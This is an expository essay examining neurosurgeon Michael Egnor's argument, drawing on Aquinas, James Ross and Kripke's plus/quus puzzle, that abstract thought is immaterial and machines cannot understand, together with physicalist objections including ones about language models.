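# Michael Egnor's argument that thought is immaterial and that machines cannot understand

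## Egnor's claim and the view of the mind behind it

Michael Egnor is an American neurosurgeon who argues that the human power to reason does not come from the brain or anything else physical, and that machines therefore cannot think. Most of his argument comes from Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who worked Aristotle's account of living things into Christian philosophy. Egnor's opponents are the many scientists and philosophers who think the mind is wholly physical.

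Egnor is a professor of neurosurgery at Stony Brook University in New York. According to the publisher Hachette Book Group, he is also a senior fellow at the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design (the claim that living things show the work of a designing mind). In Mind Matters' *Dr. Michael Egnor Reads From His New Book The Immortal Mind*, he says he has performed more than 7,000 brain operations, including one on a woman who kept up a normal conversation while he removed most of her left frontal lobe. He was at first an atheist and a materialist, but became a Christian after a night in a hospital chapel. He then reread the classic papers on mind and brain alongside Aristotle and Aquinas.

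Egnor has published much of his writing on the subject in Mind Matters, the Discovery Institute's online magazine on natural and artificial intelligence. Egnor (2018), in *Neurosurgeon Outlines Why Machines Can't Think*, based on a talk at the launch of the institute's AI centre, called machines "utterly incapable of thought". A chapter he wrote for the anthology *Minding the Brain* grew into *The Immortal Mind* (June 2025), written with the Canadian science journalist Denyse O'Leary. Some critics, including the neurologist Steven Novella, worry that such a book lends scientific credit to a religious belief. O'Leary replied in Mind Matters' *Does "The Immortal Mind" try to prove the existence of God?* that only one chapter argues for God, and that a Buddhist could accept most of the rest.

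### What comes from the brain and what does not

In a December 2025 interview, which Singju Post transcribed, Egnor listed six things that "definitely come from the brain": the regulation of heartbeat and breathing, wakefulness, movement, perception, memory and emotion. He does not attribute intellect and will, or "reason and free will" as he often puts it, to the brain. In Mind Matters' *How Logic Can Show That Your Mind Is Not Just Your Brain* (2025), he describes the intellect as the capacity to think about concepts instead of specific objects, and the will as the ability to choose on the basis of reason. On this view, if a lonely man feels an urge to adopt a puppy, the urge is an emotion caused by the brain. Working out that he would be responsible for the dog for perhaps fifteen years takes intellect, and making a decision in light of that takes will.

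The two kinds of power normally work together. Egnor's example is a student preparing for a mathematics exam, who needs a brain to stay awake, see the equations, remember them and turn the pages. A student who crams may keep only a mental picture of the symbols. Understanding what they mean is a further step, which Egnor says the brain does not perform.

Egnor accepts that people need a working brain to reason in ordinary life, and that a blow from a baseball bat will impair anyone's reasoning for a while. He holds that normal brain function is necessary for abstract thought but not sufficient for it. He is not alone in this view; The Great Ideas (2022) carries a chapter on artificial intelligence from a book that defends the same thesis. The plainest evidence from brain injury cannot settle the matter, since Egnor and his opponents both expect a concussion to impair reasoning. He has other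 clinical arguments, but his philosophical argument tries to show that no material process could be an act of understanding, regardless of what brain scans find.

Egnor's conclusion about machines depends on the stronger claim that no arrangement of matter can produce reasoning. If that is true, and a machine is nothing more than an arrangement of matter, then a machine has neither intellect nor will. Showing only that human brains do not produce reasoning would not rule it out in some other arrangement of matter.

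Even if people have an immaterial power, a machine might have one too. Egnor's argument against this draws on Aristotle's distinction between a substance, which exists and acts by its own nature, and an artifact, which someone has assembled from other things. If someone plants a piece of a bed made from a sapling and anything grows, it will be a tree, not a bed. The parts of a machine likewise have no natural tendency to do what the machine does. In the same interview, Egnor also says that a machine is by definition something without a mind. This second argument is much weaker, because anyone who thinks a machine might understand will reject the definition.

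### From one triangle to all triangles

Aquinas, following Aristotle, sorted the powers of living things into three groups. Plants grow, feed and reproduce. Animals also perceive, feel and move about. Human beings do all of this and also reason. In *More Than Material Minds* (Christianity Today, 2018), Egnor follows this scheme and counts only intellect and will as immaterial.

Suppose someone draws a triangle in blue ink on a whiteboard. A viewer sees this triangle, with its particular blue, its size and its slightly crooked sides. She can still picture it after she shuts her eyes. For Aquinas, she does this with her imagination, the power that keeps images of things we have sensed, and the image is as particular as the drawing was. It has a specific colour, and it either has a right angle or it doesn't.

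Then she understands what a triangle is, namely a closed plane figure with three straight sides. That definition includes no particular colour or size, and it applies to triangles in sand, triangles made of sticks and triangles that nobody will ever draw. Triangularity, which they all share, is a *universal*, and Thomists (followers of Aquinas) call drawing it out of the particular cases abstraction. The intellect also joins concepts into judgments, such as that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, and reasons from one judgment to the next.

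A person can understand something without being able to imagine it. Egnor's example in *What Is Abstract Thought?* (Mind Matters, 2019) is the chiliagon, a regular figure with a thousand sides, which Descartes had used to make the same point. Anyone can understand the definition, but nobody can picture the figure clearly, or at least not in a way that distinguishes it from a figure with 999 sides.

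Aquinas held that the intellect is not a body and that, unlike sight and imagination, it does not work through a bodily organ. His reason, as Thomistica's *A Thomistic Critique of Cartesian Dualism* (2018) reports it, concerns how bodies receive things. A body receives everything as something individual, as wax takes the print of one particular ring. If the intellect were a body, it would receive the forms of things in that individual condition and could know only particulars. But it does know universals, so it is not a body.

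Edward Feser, an American philosopher in the same tradition, gave a modern version of the argument in conversation with Egnor in Mind Matters' *A simple triangle can disprove materialism* (2019). Feser imagines the best case for materialism, in which the neurons of anyone who thinks about triangles fire in a triangular pattern, though as he acknowledges, they don't. He argues that this pattern would still be one particular triangle inside one person's head, with its own size and angles, and not triangularity itself.

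This argument works well against the idea that a brain state represents triangles by resembling them, but less clearly against other accounts of representation. The printed word "triangle" is a single ink mark too, yet it stands for every triangle without looking like one. A Thomist will reply that the word gets its generality from the people who read it. A physicalist may answer that brain states get theirs from what causes them and how the rest of the brain uses them. The dispute is then about what gives anything a meaning.

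Aquinas's account also explains why Egnor can call the brain necessary for thought while holding that thought is immaterial. The intellect gets its concepts from images and returns to images when it uses them, and storing images is a bodily function. Brain damage therefore deprives the intellect of the images it needs without damaging the intellect itself.

### Descartes and the physicalists

Aristotle thought that every natural thing has form and matter. In Mind Matters' *Can Traditional Philosophy Help Us Understand Mind vs. Brain?* (2021), part of a debate with the British philosopher David Papineau, Egnor explains that a tree's form is what one can understand about it and what makes it a tree, while its matter makes it this particular tree. The soul is the form of a living body, not the ghost that modern readers tend to picture. On this view, called Thomistic dualism, a human being is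 one living thing, and two of its powers, intellect and will, are not powers of any organ.

In the seventeenth century, René Descartes held that mind and body are two substances, each able to exist without the other. In *Hylemorphic Dualism* (another name for Thomistic dualism), Oderberg lists the usual objections to Descartes's view: how such a mind could act on a body, how it is related to the body, and what makes it the same mind from one day to the next. Egnor said in Mind Matters (2022) that he has a great deal of sympathy for Descartes's view but finds it "bad metaphysics". He also blames Descartes for the modern puzzle about mind and brain, because Descartes treated the living body as a machine with a soul inside it, and later scientists dropped the soul but still treated the body as a machine.

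Egnor sometimes departs from the Thomistic view. He has called people "chimeras: material beings with immaterial souls", which sounds like two things joined together. In Mind Matters' *The Unique Properties of the Human Mind* he describes the soul as "a bag of activities" and his own view as "quasi Aristotelian", whereas for Aquinas the soul is what makes the activities possible. He also accepts reports that patients near death saw the operating room from outside their bodies, although by his own account sight comes from the brain. Asked about this, he appealed to Aquinas's idea that souls after death perceive by divine light. The case for an immaterial intellect depends only on the claim that understanding has no bodily organ, not on these other views.

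Physicalism is the view that minds are wholly physical, or that the physical facts wholly determine them. Egnor calls it materialism, and in Mind Matters' *Human Mind* (2025) he sums it up as the claim that all mind states are brain states. That summary is too narrow because it fits identity theory, which holds that a thought is a brain process, but many physicalists are functionalists, who think a state is a thought because of the role it plays. Functionalism matters more for machines, because in principle something other than a brain could have states that play the same role.

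Papineau raised two objections in their debate. Egnor had said that thinking of a thing means having its form in one's soul without becoming that thing. Papineau replied that saying the form of Lima is in someone's soul explains one mystery by another. His second objection was about causes. What people think and decide affects how their bodies move, presumably through nerve signals from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Biochemists find only physical forces at work there, so Papineau questioned what forms and souls could add.

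Egnor replied that biology is full of purposes, since a heart is for something, and then turned to quantum mechanics. Papineau said he had spent his life trying to fit purposes and intelligibility into the scientific picture. Egnor did not answer the objection about causes. Thomists have a better reply, that a form makes molecules parts of a living, deciding animal and is not an extra force pushing on them. This avoids Descartes's problem of how two separate things, mind and body, could interact. It does not settle Papineau's question of whether the physical account of those nerve signals is complete without the soul.

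### Being about something, and being about one definite thing

Much of the dispute also concerns *intentionality*, which means the "aboutness" of thoughts, not specifically the intention to act. A thought can be about Lima, for example, but a pebble is not about anything. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano treated intentionality as the defining feature of the mental. Egnor follows him, holding that every thought has a meaning and that no material thing has one in itself.

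On Egnor's own terms, though, aboutness alone does not separate intellect from matter. He grants that his dog grasps the meaning of bacon, and he holds that a dog's powers are all material. If both are true, some material creature has states with a meaning. He says that the dog enjoys her food but lacks abstraction, so she never thinks about nutrition. A Thomist can add that a living animal is more than the bare matter physicists describe. But the argument then depends on abstract thought in particular, and on what is special about its content.

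The proposed answer is that a thought's content is *determinate*. Feser (2017) calls a thought determinate if there is a fact of the matter about which of several possible meanings it has. The blue triangle might stand for triangles in general, for blue triangles, for a mountain or for a slice of pizza, and inspecting the ink cannot settle which. Feser would say that when someone thinks of triangles in general, the thought is about them and not about any of the other things.

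Being determinate in this sense is different from being precisely measured or causally determined by earlier events. A perfectly drawn triangle would be just as open to several readings as a crooked one. Egnor blurs these distinctions when he supports the argument with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely certain pairs of physical quantities can be known together.

James Ross, an American philosopher who drew on Aquinas's tradition and on twentieth-century analytic philosophy, developed the modern form of the argument from determinacy. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, accepted that biology could explain the minds of clams and vultures, but not human thought that can be true or false and has logical or mathematical form. He argued that a physical process never carries out one definite function of the kind such thought involves. Feser (2013), in *Kripke,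 Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, filled in parts of the argument that Ross had only sketched and replied to critics. Egnor names both men as the argument's leading modern advocates.

Egnor and the physicalists disagree about whether thought is definite in a way that matter cannot be, and about whether a machine that performs like a thinker could still understand nothing. Feser (2026) objects to defining intelligence as a capacity for tasks in mathematics, language and science. Those capacities follow from intelligence, he says, and immaturity or brain damage can block them. For Feser, intelligence itself consists in forming concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. This explains how a person could have an intellect and still fail the tasks. But to deny that a machine that passes them has an intellect, one needs a reason to think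 its answers come from something other than concepts and reasoning. Ross's argument is meant to supply that reason.

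## James Ross's argument that physical processes carry out no definite function

A calculator shows 5 when someone enters 2 + 3, and people naturally say that it has added. Ross denies this, though not because he thinks calculators unreliable. On his view adding is one definite operation, which people perform when they add. Nothing in a calculator makes what it does that operation and not a different one with the same results so far. He holds that the same goes for everything physical, and argues as follows:

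1. Some thinking is determinate among incompossible functions.
2. No physical process is determinate among incompossible functions.
3. Therefore some thinking is not wholly a physical process.

Ross uses *pure function* to mean an abstract operation, such as adding, squaring or a form of inference, that determines the result in every possible case. Two functions are *incompossible* if they give different results in some possible case, so that carrying out one excludes carrying out the other. Determinate thinking carries out one pure function and none that is incompossible with it. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether the premises are true. One clear case of determinate thinking would be enough for the argument.

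### The whole function in one act

Someone who adds 10 and 6 and writes down 16 has not squared anything, even though 16 is the square of 4. Ross says that to square 4, she has to think in the form N × N = N², which covers every number, including numbers too long for her to read out. Similarly, a person who adds 11 and 11 is carrying out an operation that would have given 44 if the numbers had been 22 and 22 and she had made no mistake.

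Nobody can add numbers with a trillion digits, but Ross treats this as a limit on the person, not on the operation, much like his own inability to reason in Portuguese. Mistakes don't undermine his argument either, because a pupil who forgets to carry a digit is still adding, though badly. A pupil who guesses isn't adding, even if the guess is right.

Adding is therefore not the same as producing a certain list of answers. Ross imagines a device that goes to an address, collects an envelope containing the answer and hands it over unopened. Such a device could give all the same answers as addition without adding. He compares the list of answers to the tail of a comet, because the function determines the list but is not identical to it.

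Ross has the most at stake in the case of logic. *Modus ponens* is the form of inference "if p then q; p; therefore q". For example, if it is raining, the streets are wet; it is raining; therefore the streets are wet. The form is valid, which means that no argument of that form, on any subject, has true premises and a false conclusion. Every such argument is valid because of its form, even if its premises are false.

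If people only ever came close to modus ponens, their reasoning would fit both modus ponens and some rival form that matches it in every argument they have considered but elsewhere leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Nothing would then determine whether they had reasoned validly. An inference that is only nearly valid is invalid. Ross requires only that the reasoning definitely have some valid form, because every valid argument also fits some invalid form, such as "P, therefore C".

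One might object that validity belongs to arguments and not to anyone's thinking, so the rain argument is valid whatever goes on in the reader's head. The philosopher Peter Dillard made a similar objection. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, answered that Ross is asking whether anybody's thoughts follow one form of inference rather than another, not whether logical connections exist. That answer seems right, because if there were no fact about which form a person was using, the validity of modus ponens would not make her reasoning valid.

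### Plus and quus

For the premise about physical processes, Ross borrowed an example from Saul Kripke, an American philosopher and logician. In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, Kripke invented a function called *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57  
x quus y = 5, otherwise

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 52 and 3 | 55 | 55 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

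The 5 in the first row is the ordinary sum of 2 and 3. The functions give different results only in the last row.

If nobody has ever entered a number as large as 57 on a calculator, everything it has done fits both plus and quus. If someone then enters 68 + 57 and gets 125, that rules out quus as Kripke defined it, but not a similar function with a higher threshold, such as the 3,998,702 Feser suggests. If the calculator also gives the sum for numbers that large, a still higher threshold can always be chosen.

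The threshold can also lie beyond anything the machine will ever compute. Ross describes a function that gives the sum for the first 10⁴⁰ years and the sum plus one after that, when, on the estimates he had in mind, the universe will be over. Kripke had already applied the same idea to people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* calls one version "skaddition". Its answers match addition for all numbers small enough for a person to have any disposition to add them in a lifetime, and are 5 for the rest.

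Ross argues that even a machine that ran for ever would not show which function it was carrying out, because infinitely many answers can still leave out those that distinguish one function from another. A machine could add every pair of even numbers, and its answers would still fit a function that differs from addition only for odd numbers. To exclude every rival function, the machine would have to produce every possible answer, including those it would have given if someone had pressed other keys. But a machine that computes 2 + 3 at noon cannot also have computed 7 + 8 at noon instead, a point Ross calls "the heart of the matter".

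The far-off cases where addition and quus give different answers would only reveal the difference between them. If a machine were carrying out quus, its answer of 5 to 2 and 3 would already be a result of quus and not a sum, even though the number is the same. So the indeterminacy, if there is any, affects every calculation, including the first.

### Looking inside the machine

Ross says that tracing a machine's circuits would not settle which function it carries out, "no matter how minutely" one describes the inner mechanism, but he does little to explain why. Kripke gave a better explanation in an unpublished 1984 lecture, and Burgess (2016) reconstructs it in *Kripke on Functionalism*.

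Real machines wear out and break. Suppose that one day the calculator shows 5 for 68 + 57. This is a fault if it is an adding machine, but the correct answer if it is a quus machine. The engineer can describe which currents flowed, but a thing malfunctions only if it fails to do what it ought to do, and physics does not include facts about what a thing ought to do. A physical description can show at most that the calculator is faulty *considered as* an adding machine, or sound considered as a quus machine. We ordinarily rely on the designer's intentions to choose between these descriptions. But an intention is a thought, so someone who wants physical facts alone to fix the function cannot appeal to it.

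For this reason Ross takes the indeterminacy to be a fact about the process, not a limit on what anyone can find out. A coin in a sealed box has landed heads or tails even though nobody can see which, but Ross thinks there is no such hidden fact about the calculator's function. Feser quotes a 2008 restatement of the argument in which Ross insists that it is "not just an epistemic claim". Kripke likewise insisted that even an omniscient God could not find such a fact.

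Ross still accepts that nature has mathematical laws and definite structures, such as the ring of carbon atoms in benzene. The ring isn't a pure function, because describing it requires mentioning the atoms. A falling stone is a harder case, because a formula relates the distance it falls to the time it takes. Ross says the stone fits a rival formula equally well, one that differs only in cases that never occur. The rival formula is just as idealised as the usual one, so his argument doesn't depend on air resistance or on the fact that physicists idealise.

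The claim that physical processes carry out no definite function is the more contestable half of Ross's argument. Physicalists can answer that a calculator's function depends on what it would do with other inputs as well as on what it has done. Ross denies that any physical feature could settle all those cases, and much of his argument depends on that denial.

### Why Ross says that the machine does neither

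Kripke's own argument was about people. A woman who has never dealt with a number as large as 57 adds 68 and 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that by "plus" she has always meant quus, so she should have said 5 to be consistent. She can't refute him from her past answers, which fit both functions. If she says that she had a rule in mind, he asks what she meant by the words of the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) stresses that the sceptic allows her a perfect memory and every fact about her mind and behaviour. He concludes that if she still can't point to a fact that makes it plus, there is no such fact. The same reasoning applies to every other word, so he concludes that nobody means anything by any word.

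Kripke called this result "insane and intolerable". On Wittgenstein's behalf, he proposed that we may still say someone means plus if her answers agree well enough with those of the people around her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he was expounding a problem and endorsed neither the sceptic's argument nor this solution. Philosophers still disagree about both, and Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, describes the issues as no closer to a resolution than when Kripke raised them.

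Ross thinks Kripke drew the wrong conclusion. Ross says the machine does not add, whereas the sceptic says there is no fact about whether it does. Adding excludes carrying out quus, so if nothing about the machine makes it do one rather than the other, it does neither. Ross then reverses the sceptic's reasoning about people. A human being who was only a physical object would carry out no definite function, but human beings do add, so they are not only physical objects.

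Ross argues that machines only *simulate* functions, meaning that they produce the results a function would produce without carrying it out, which he calls realising it. Machines add "the way puppets walk", he writes. We call this adding because they get the results we do, perhaps more reliably. He also compares them to a flight simulator, which gives pilots real training although nobody flies. His claim doesn't predict that machines will get sums wrong, so no record of correct answers could count against it.

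In a final footnote he adds that machines handle signals, not numbers. People read the signals as numerals, and a numeral is no more a number than the word "horse" is a horse. This shows very little on its own, because brain cells pass signals too. The point separates people from machines only if something else has already shown that thinking is more than what brain cells do.

### Functionalism

Functionalists seem able to avoid Ross's argument because they do not identify thinking with any particular physical process. Old adding machines turned gears, and modern ones use electronic circuits. If adding were the turning of gears, no electronic device could add. Functionalists say that adding is the pattern the two machines share. To carry a one, for example, one machine moves a gear and the other sends a pulse.

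Ross agrees that adding can't be the turning of gears, but thinks that identifying it with a pattern, as the functionalist does, makes the problem worse. The sequence of the gears' physical states fits the pattern for plus, but it also fits the pattern for some variant of quus. Since the functionalist has set aside everything except the pattern, and the physical states don't determine a single pattern, the functionalist has nothing left to identify with adding.

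Kripke had made much the same point in a long footnote, observing that any physical object could count as an imperfect version of many different programs. We can ask a calculator's manufacturer which program was intended, but the brain has no manufacturer to ask, and Burgess notes that functionalists don't usually want to appeal to a divine designer. Most familiar objections to functionalism concern pain and other feelings, which functionalists have always had trouble explaining. Kripke and Ross instead object to its account of calculation, where the comparison between mind and computer looks most convincing.

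### Whether people only simulate addition too

A physicalist could accept everything Ross says about machines and apply it to people as well. Perhaps addition is an ideal that nobody carries out, just as there are no perfect triangles in nature. On this view, people do something close enough to addition for shopping and engineering.

Ross calls the cost of this reply "astronomical". Anyone who says that people never really add must have in mind what adding is, as distinct from quus and all the other rivals, or she isn't denying anything definite. But defining addition, or denying that anyone performs it, is itself thinking in a definite form, so her denial requires the kind of thought that she says nobody has. Ross thinks a more cautious version, that we might be simulating without knowing it, also fails, because a person who wrongly believes that she is adding, and has a clear idea of what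 that would be, already has a determinate thought.

Feser raises further problems. If nobody ever reasons in a valid form, then no argument anybody gives is valid, including the physicalist's. The natural sciences, which philosophers usually invoke to defend physicalism, also rely on mathematics and logic throughout.

This is a strong answer to someone who believes in pure functions and says that people merely approximate them. A more thoroughgoing opponent will say that her word "addition" has only the meaning that shared use gives it, and that this is definite enough for mathematics. Dillard suggested a version of this view, drawing on the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which people count as meaning the same by a word so long as their use of it doesn't provoke puzzled looks. Feser objected that invalid reasoning can fail to puzzle people. Many will nod at "if it is raining, the streets are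 wet; the streets are wet; so it is raining", which is invalid because a burst pipe would wet them too. He also objected that a puzzled look needs interpreting as much as a word does. These objections rule out puzzled looks as a test, but not every attempt to explain meaning by shared use.

Ross's opponents can also ask why thought should escape a problem that affects everything else. Kripke considered the suggestion that meaning plus is a basic state of mind, not built out of behaviour, mental images or anything else. He thought it "desperate", because it did not explain how a state of a finite mind could cover infinitely many sums. Feser replies that Kripke simply assumes that meaning must be explicable in other terms. He appeals to a scholastic distinction between two kinds of sign. Smoke is a sign of fire, but it is also a thing in its own right, so one can ask what makes it a sign of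 fire and not of something else. A concept, he says, has no nature apart from what it is about, so the sceptic's question does not arise.

If concepts in this sense exist, they answer the sceptic. But the distinction describes what a thought would have to be like without explaining how a human being comes to have one. Feser admits that some mystery may remain and prefers it to incoherence. His preference is reasonable only if denying determinate thought is incoherent, so it depends on Ross's answer to the claim that we only simulate functions such as adding. Ross ended that discussion by challenging his opponents to explain what these functions are that nobody can perform, why mathematics succeeds, and how adding differs from simulating it. Even if they fail, they have to concede only that thought is determinate, and can still hold that some physical processes are determinate too.

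### How far Ross takes the conclusion

The word "wholly" limits Ross's conclusion. He argues against the view that thoughts are "no more than" physical, but he grants that human thinking may need a physical medium, such as speech, and may be impossible without sensation or feeling, just as a gesture is impossible without some movement of the body.

In a footnote he goes further and agrees with Aquinas that the brain is not the organ of thought. A brain has a limited number of possible states, say 10¹⁴⁰. Yet he says that no theorem of arithmetic is in principle beyond human understanding, if we ignore accidents such as length and differences in intelligence. This is a separate argument, and few physicalists will grant its premise about theorems, since they have no reason to expect that a finite brain could understand everything.

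Nearly all of Ross's examples come from arithmetic and logic. He believes that every kind of thinking is determinate, including hoping, doubting and plain assertion, but he concedes that this is "harder to make cogent". He argues that whenever a person thinks something, other people could have thought the same thing, or she could have thought it at another time. Each thought is therefore of a general kind that, like adding, covers endless cases that never happen. This step is less secure than the one about arithmetic. Addition has an exact definition that separates it from quus in every case, whereas a person who judges that the Greeks were courageous may have no settled view about where courage ends and recklessness begins. Ross allows that we may be unable to spell out the forms of such thoughts, but he gives no independent way to tell a definite form that nobody can state from an indefinite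 one.

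## Egnor's own arguments and the objections to them

Egnor traces the argument that Ross and Feser defend back to Plato and Aristotle. The version he published in May 2025 is about exactness and leaves out functions altogether. In Mind Matters he gives it in three steps, which amount to this:

1. The content of an abstract thought can be exact and unambiguous.
2. No material thing can have content that is exact and unambiguous.
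3. Therefore abstract thought is not material.

Egnor's examples of exact concepts include the number 7 and the point in geometry, which has a location but no size or colour. Every point that anyone sees or imagines is a dot with some width. Physical lines and drawn triangles are never perfect either. Egnor traces this inexactness to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and concludes that brain states, being material, are never exact.

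### Exact and unambiguous

Egnor's support for his second premise concerns only exactness of shape or measurement, which is irrelevant to whether a material thing can have one meaning and not another. A shaky handwritten 7 is inexact but not ambiguous, since anyone who knows the numerals can read it. A perfectly straight vertical stroke is exact, but it could be the number one, a letter or a tally mark.

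The claim that matter is always inexact is also doubtful. The uncertainty principle applies only to certain pairs of quantities, such as position and momentum, and a carbon nucleus has exactly six protons. Engineers also design digital machines to tolerate small physical variations. The voltages in a calculator drift a little, but its circuits treat any voltage in one range as a 1 and any in another as a 0, so the sum is still exact.

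Ross's argument doesn't depend on machines being physically imperfect. An adding machine whose gears never slipped or wore out would still fit some variant of quus as well as it fitted addition. Ross says that the indeterminacy he means "is different from" the gap between an idealised law and a real object.

In a footnote, Ross says that matter is, in another sense, more determinate than thought. Suppose a woman correctly judges that someone is knocking on her door. Her judgment doesn't specify who it is, how hard they are knocking or with which hand, but the knock itself has all these details and endlessly more. "It takes a lakeful of reality for one drop of truth," Ross writes. This is nearly the reverse of Egnor's view that thought is determinate and matter is indeterminate.

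Egnor was not the first to connect the two ideas. Ross says that machines simulate functions just as rectangular doors approximate Euclid's rectangles. Feser argues that a circular pattern of activity in the brain would be imperfect enough to count as an oval or a thousand-sided figure instead. He also counts the vagueness of mental pictures, which the chiliagon illustrates, as a kind of indeterminacy. That vagueness is good evidence that concepts are not mental pictures, but it doesn't rule out that something material could have a definite content.

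### The content fallacy

Egnor expects materialists to reply that our concepts are only close approximations. He answers that the concepts of geometry and logic are exact, and that materialists rely on exact logic whenever they argue. But a physicalist can agree that the concept of a triangle is exact and still ask why the brain state that carries it has to be exact too, since a smudged line of print can carry Euclid's exact definition.

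In a 1998 article on Aquinas, the philosopher Robert Pasnau called this kind of mistake the *content fallacy*, which confuses facts about what a thought is about with facts about the thought itself. Feser gives the crude example of concluding that Bob's thought is red because Bob is thinking about a red sports car. Pasnau was criticizing a passage in which Aquinas argues that the intellect is immaterial and cannot decay because it knows universals, which it considers apart from matter. Pasnau did not accuse Ross of the fallacy, but others have raised it with Feser as an objection to Ross.

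Feser replies that Aquinas and Ross are reasoning in a different way:

1. The objects of thought have a certain property, which entails that they are immaterial.
2. Thought itself has that property too.
3. Therefore thought is immaterial.

This argument is valid. For Aquinas the property is universality, since a thought about circles applies to every circle. For Ross it is determinacy. Modus ponens is one definite form of inference, and a person's reasoning can definitely have that form. This second claim is about the reasoning itself, so Ross is not simply transferring a property from the object to the thought. A critic has to deny that the reasoning has the property or argue that a physical process could have it.

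Feser's reply doesn't answer the objection to the argument from exactness. A triangle is exact because its sides are perfectly straight, but a thought has no sides. If Egnor infers that the thought must be exact because the triangle is, he commits the fallacy. He could say instead that the thought is exact because it has one content and no other. That avoids the fallacy, but it is the same as saying that the thought is determinate, and imperfect triangles and quantum physics are no longer relevant. He would need an example like quus to show that matter can't have determinate content. Ross only sketches a parallel argument from the definiteness of a thought's content, as opposed to its form.

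Egnor might fill the gap with a principle he defended in Mind Matters in 2019, that a cause cannot give what it does not have, just as a person can't impart momentum without having some. So matter cannot give rise to anything immaterial. Applying this to abstract thought assumes that such thought is immaterial, which he has to prove. The principle also needs qualifying, because striking a cold match produces a flame. Egnor follows Aquinas in saying that the effect must be in the cause "in some sense". If having the power to produce the effect counts, the principle doesn't rule out a brain that produces exact thoughts.

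### A brain trace for "Good"

In 2015 Egnor gave a different argument, about how the brain could store a universal such as Good. He supposes that the concept is an *engram*, a physical trace like the one a memory leaves in the brain. His example is a clump of protein two millimetres from the tip of the left hippocampus, a structure involved in memory. He argues that nothing about the protein makes it mean Good, so the brain would need another engram to decode it. That engram would need decoding too, and so on without end. Egnor concludes that a trace for Good presupposes the concept it was meant to explain.

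The biologist Jerry Coyne (2015), in *So you don't think people believe in dualistic free will?*, objected that one could say the same of anything. If the brain needs a second engram to decode the one for Good, it also needs a second engram to decode the one for an apple. A Thomist may answer that the idea of an apple is also a universal. But the objection also applies to the memory of one particular apple, and Egnor says that memory comes from the brain. If the regress is real, it rules out physical memories as well as physical concepts.

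Egnor later put the point in terms of maps. In *Do Epileptic Seizures Cause Abstract Thoughts?* (2019), he allows that the brain might contain a map of the concept of a triangle, but says that one must have the concept before one can map it. A cartographer does need a coastline before she can draw it, but physicalists don't think that anyone draws or reads the traces in a brain. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room cools and switches on the heating without anything inside the thermostat interpreting it. On their view, a brain trace likewise gets its content from what causes it and what it then causes.

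Feser has a better objection to this view, which he takes from the philosopher John Haldane. Every triangle is also a *trilateral*, a figure with three sides. Because they are the same figure, whatever a triangle causes in someone's brain, a trilateral causes too. But having three angles and having three sides are different concepts, and it takes some geometry to show that they always go together. A physicalist can answer that people use the two concepts differently, since one leads a person to count corners and the other to count sides. Ross would then ask what makes that use fit one definite rule and not a rival. The dispute is then about determinacy again and no longer about the regress.

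### Broccoli and the word processor

In his 2018 article on why machines can't think, Egnor argues that computation is "blind to meaning" and that people supply whatever meaning its results have. One of his examples is a word processor, which handles "broccoli tastes good" and "broccoli tastes bad" in the same way even though the sentences have opposite meanings. Another is a digital camera, which works the same way whether it photographs a sunny day or a starry night.

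The example does show that a word processor makes no use of the difference between praising broccoli and condemning it. But it proves very little that one machine can handle both sentences, because one brain can too. The two computations also differ slightly, since the machine stores different letters for each sentence.

The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit has argued with Egnor about computers for years. In *I Did Warn You* (2018) he criticised another of Egnor's comparisons, between a computer that learns and a book whose binding cracks where readers open it most. Shallit replied that a book only stores information, while a computer also processes it, making comparisons and doing different things depending on the result. He later gave two examples of computations that he thinks obviously have meaning. One is a program that finds that the infinite sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. The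 other is weather forecasting, which he said could hardly be so accurate if the computations meant nothing.

In *Jeffrey Shallit, a computer scientist, doesn't know how computers work*, Egnor (2020) answered that the programmer and the user do all the thinking in these cases. A printing press does not understand *Hamlet*, though Shakespeare and his readers do. People likewise choose what weather data to collect, write the programs and interpret the results.

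Egnor is right that accuracy doesn't prove understanding. A tree's rings are a good record of past rainfall, though the tree understands nothing about rain. But he overlooks Shallit's point about processing in his comparison with a printing press. The press only reproduces what Shakespeare wrote, whereas the program can give its user an answer that neither she nor the programmer knew.

Egnor also gave the example of the word "lie", which can mean to recline or to tell a falsehood. He said that a computer cannot tell these meanings apart by itself and can respond to the context only if programmers have arranged for it to do so. This is a fair description of an old word processor, but not of a language model, the kind of program behind current chatbots. A language model learns from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, without anyone writing a rule for "lie". The surrounding words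 change the numbers it computes for that word, and those numbers affect what it writes afterwards.

The same is true of the broccoli sentences. The model runs the same program on both, but "good" and "bad" produce different internal states, and the model is likely to continue the two sentences differently. So the word processor example does not apply to the model. Egnor can still say that different numbers inside a machine are no more a meaning than different marks on paper. But then he needs to explain why no internal state of a machine could have a meaning, whatever its effects, and the word processor example doesn't show why.

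### Numbers without end

In June 2025 Egnor argued from the size of the numbers people can think about. In Mind Matters he contrasts the intellect with vision, which has limited resolution because the eye has a limited number of receptor cells. There is no such limit on numbers. He can think of 7 × 10²⁷, then of twice that, and so on for ever. He asks how a brain with finitely many neurons could produce infinitely many states of the intellect. (He describes 7 × 10²⁷ as roughly the number of atoms in the universe. It is about the number in one human body; the observable universe has something like 10⁸⁰.)

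But nobody ever has infinitely many thoughts. Egnor shows only that people can always think of a larger number, and a finite rule can explain that. The instruction "Write a 1, and keep adding zeros" produces larger and larger numerals without end. Ross gives a four-line program that prints the cubes of successive whole numbers for as long as the machine runs. He uses it to make a different point, that whatever the machine has printed so far, it might have been doing something other than printing cubes.

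A real computer would eventually run out of memory, but people have limits too. Egnor can think of 7 × 10²⁷ easily because the notation is short. Nobody could grasp a number whose shortest description would take a thousand years to read.

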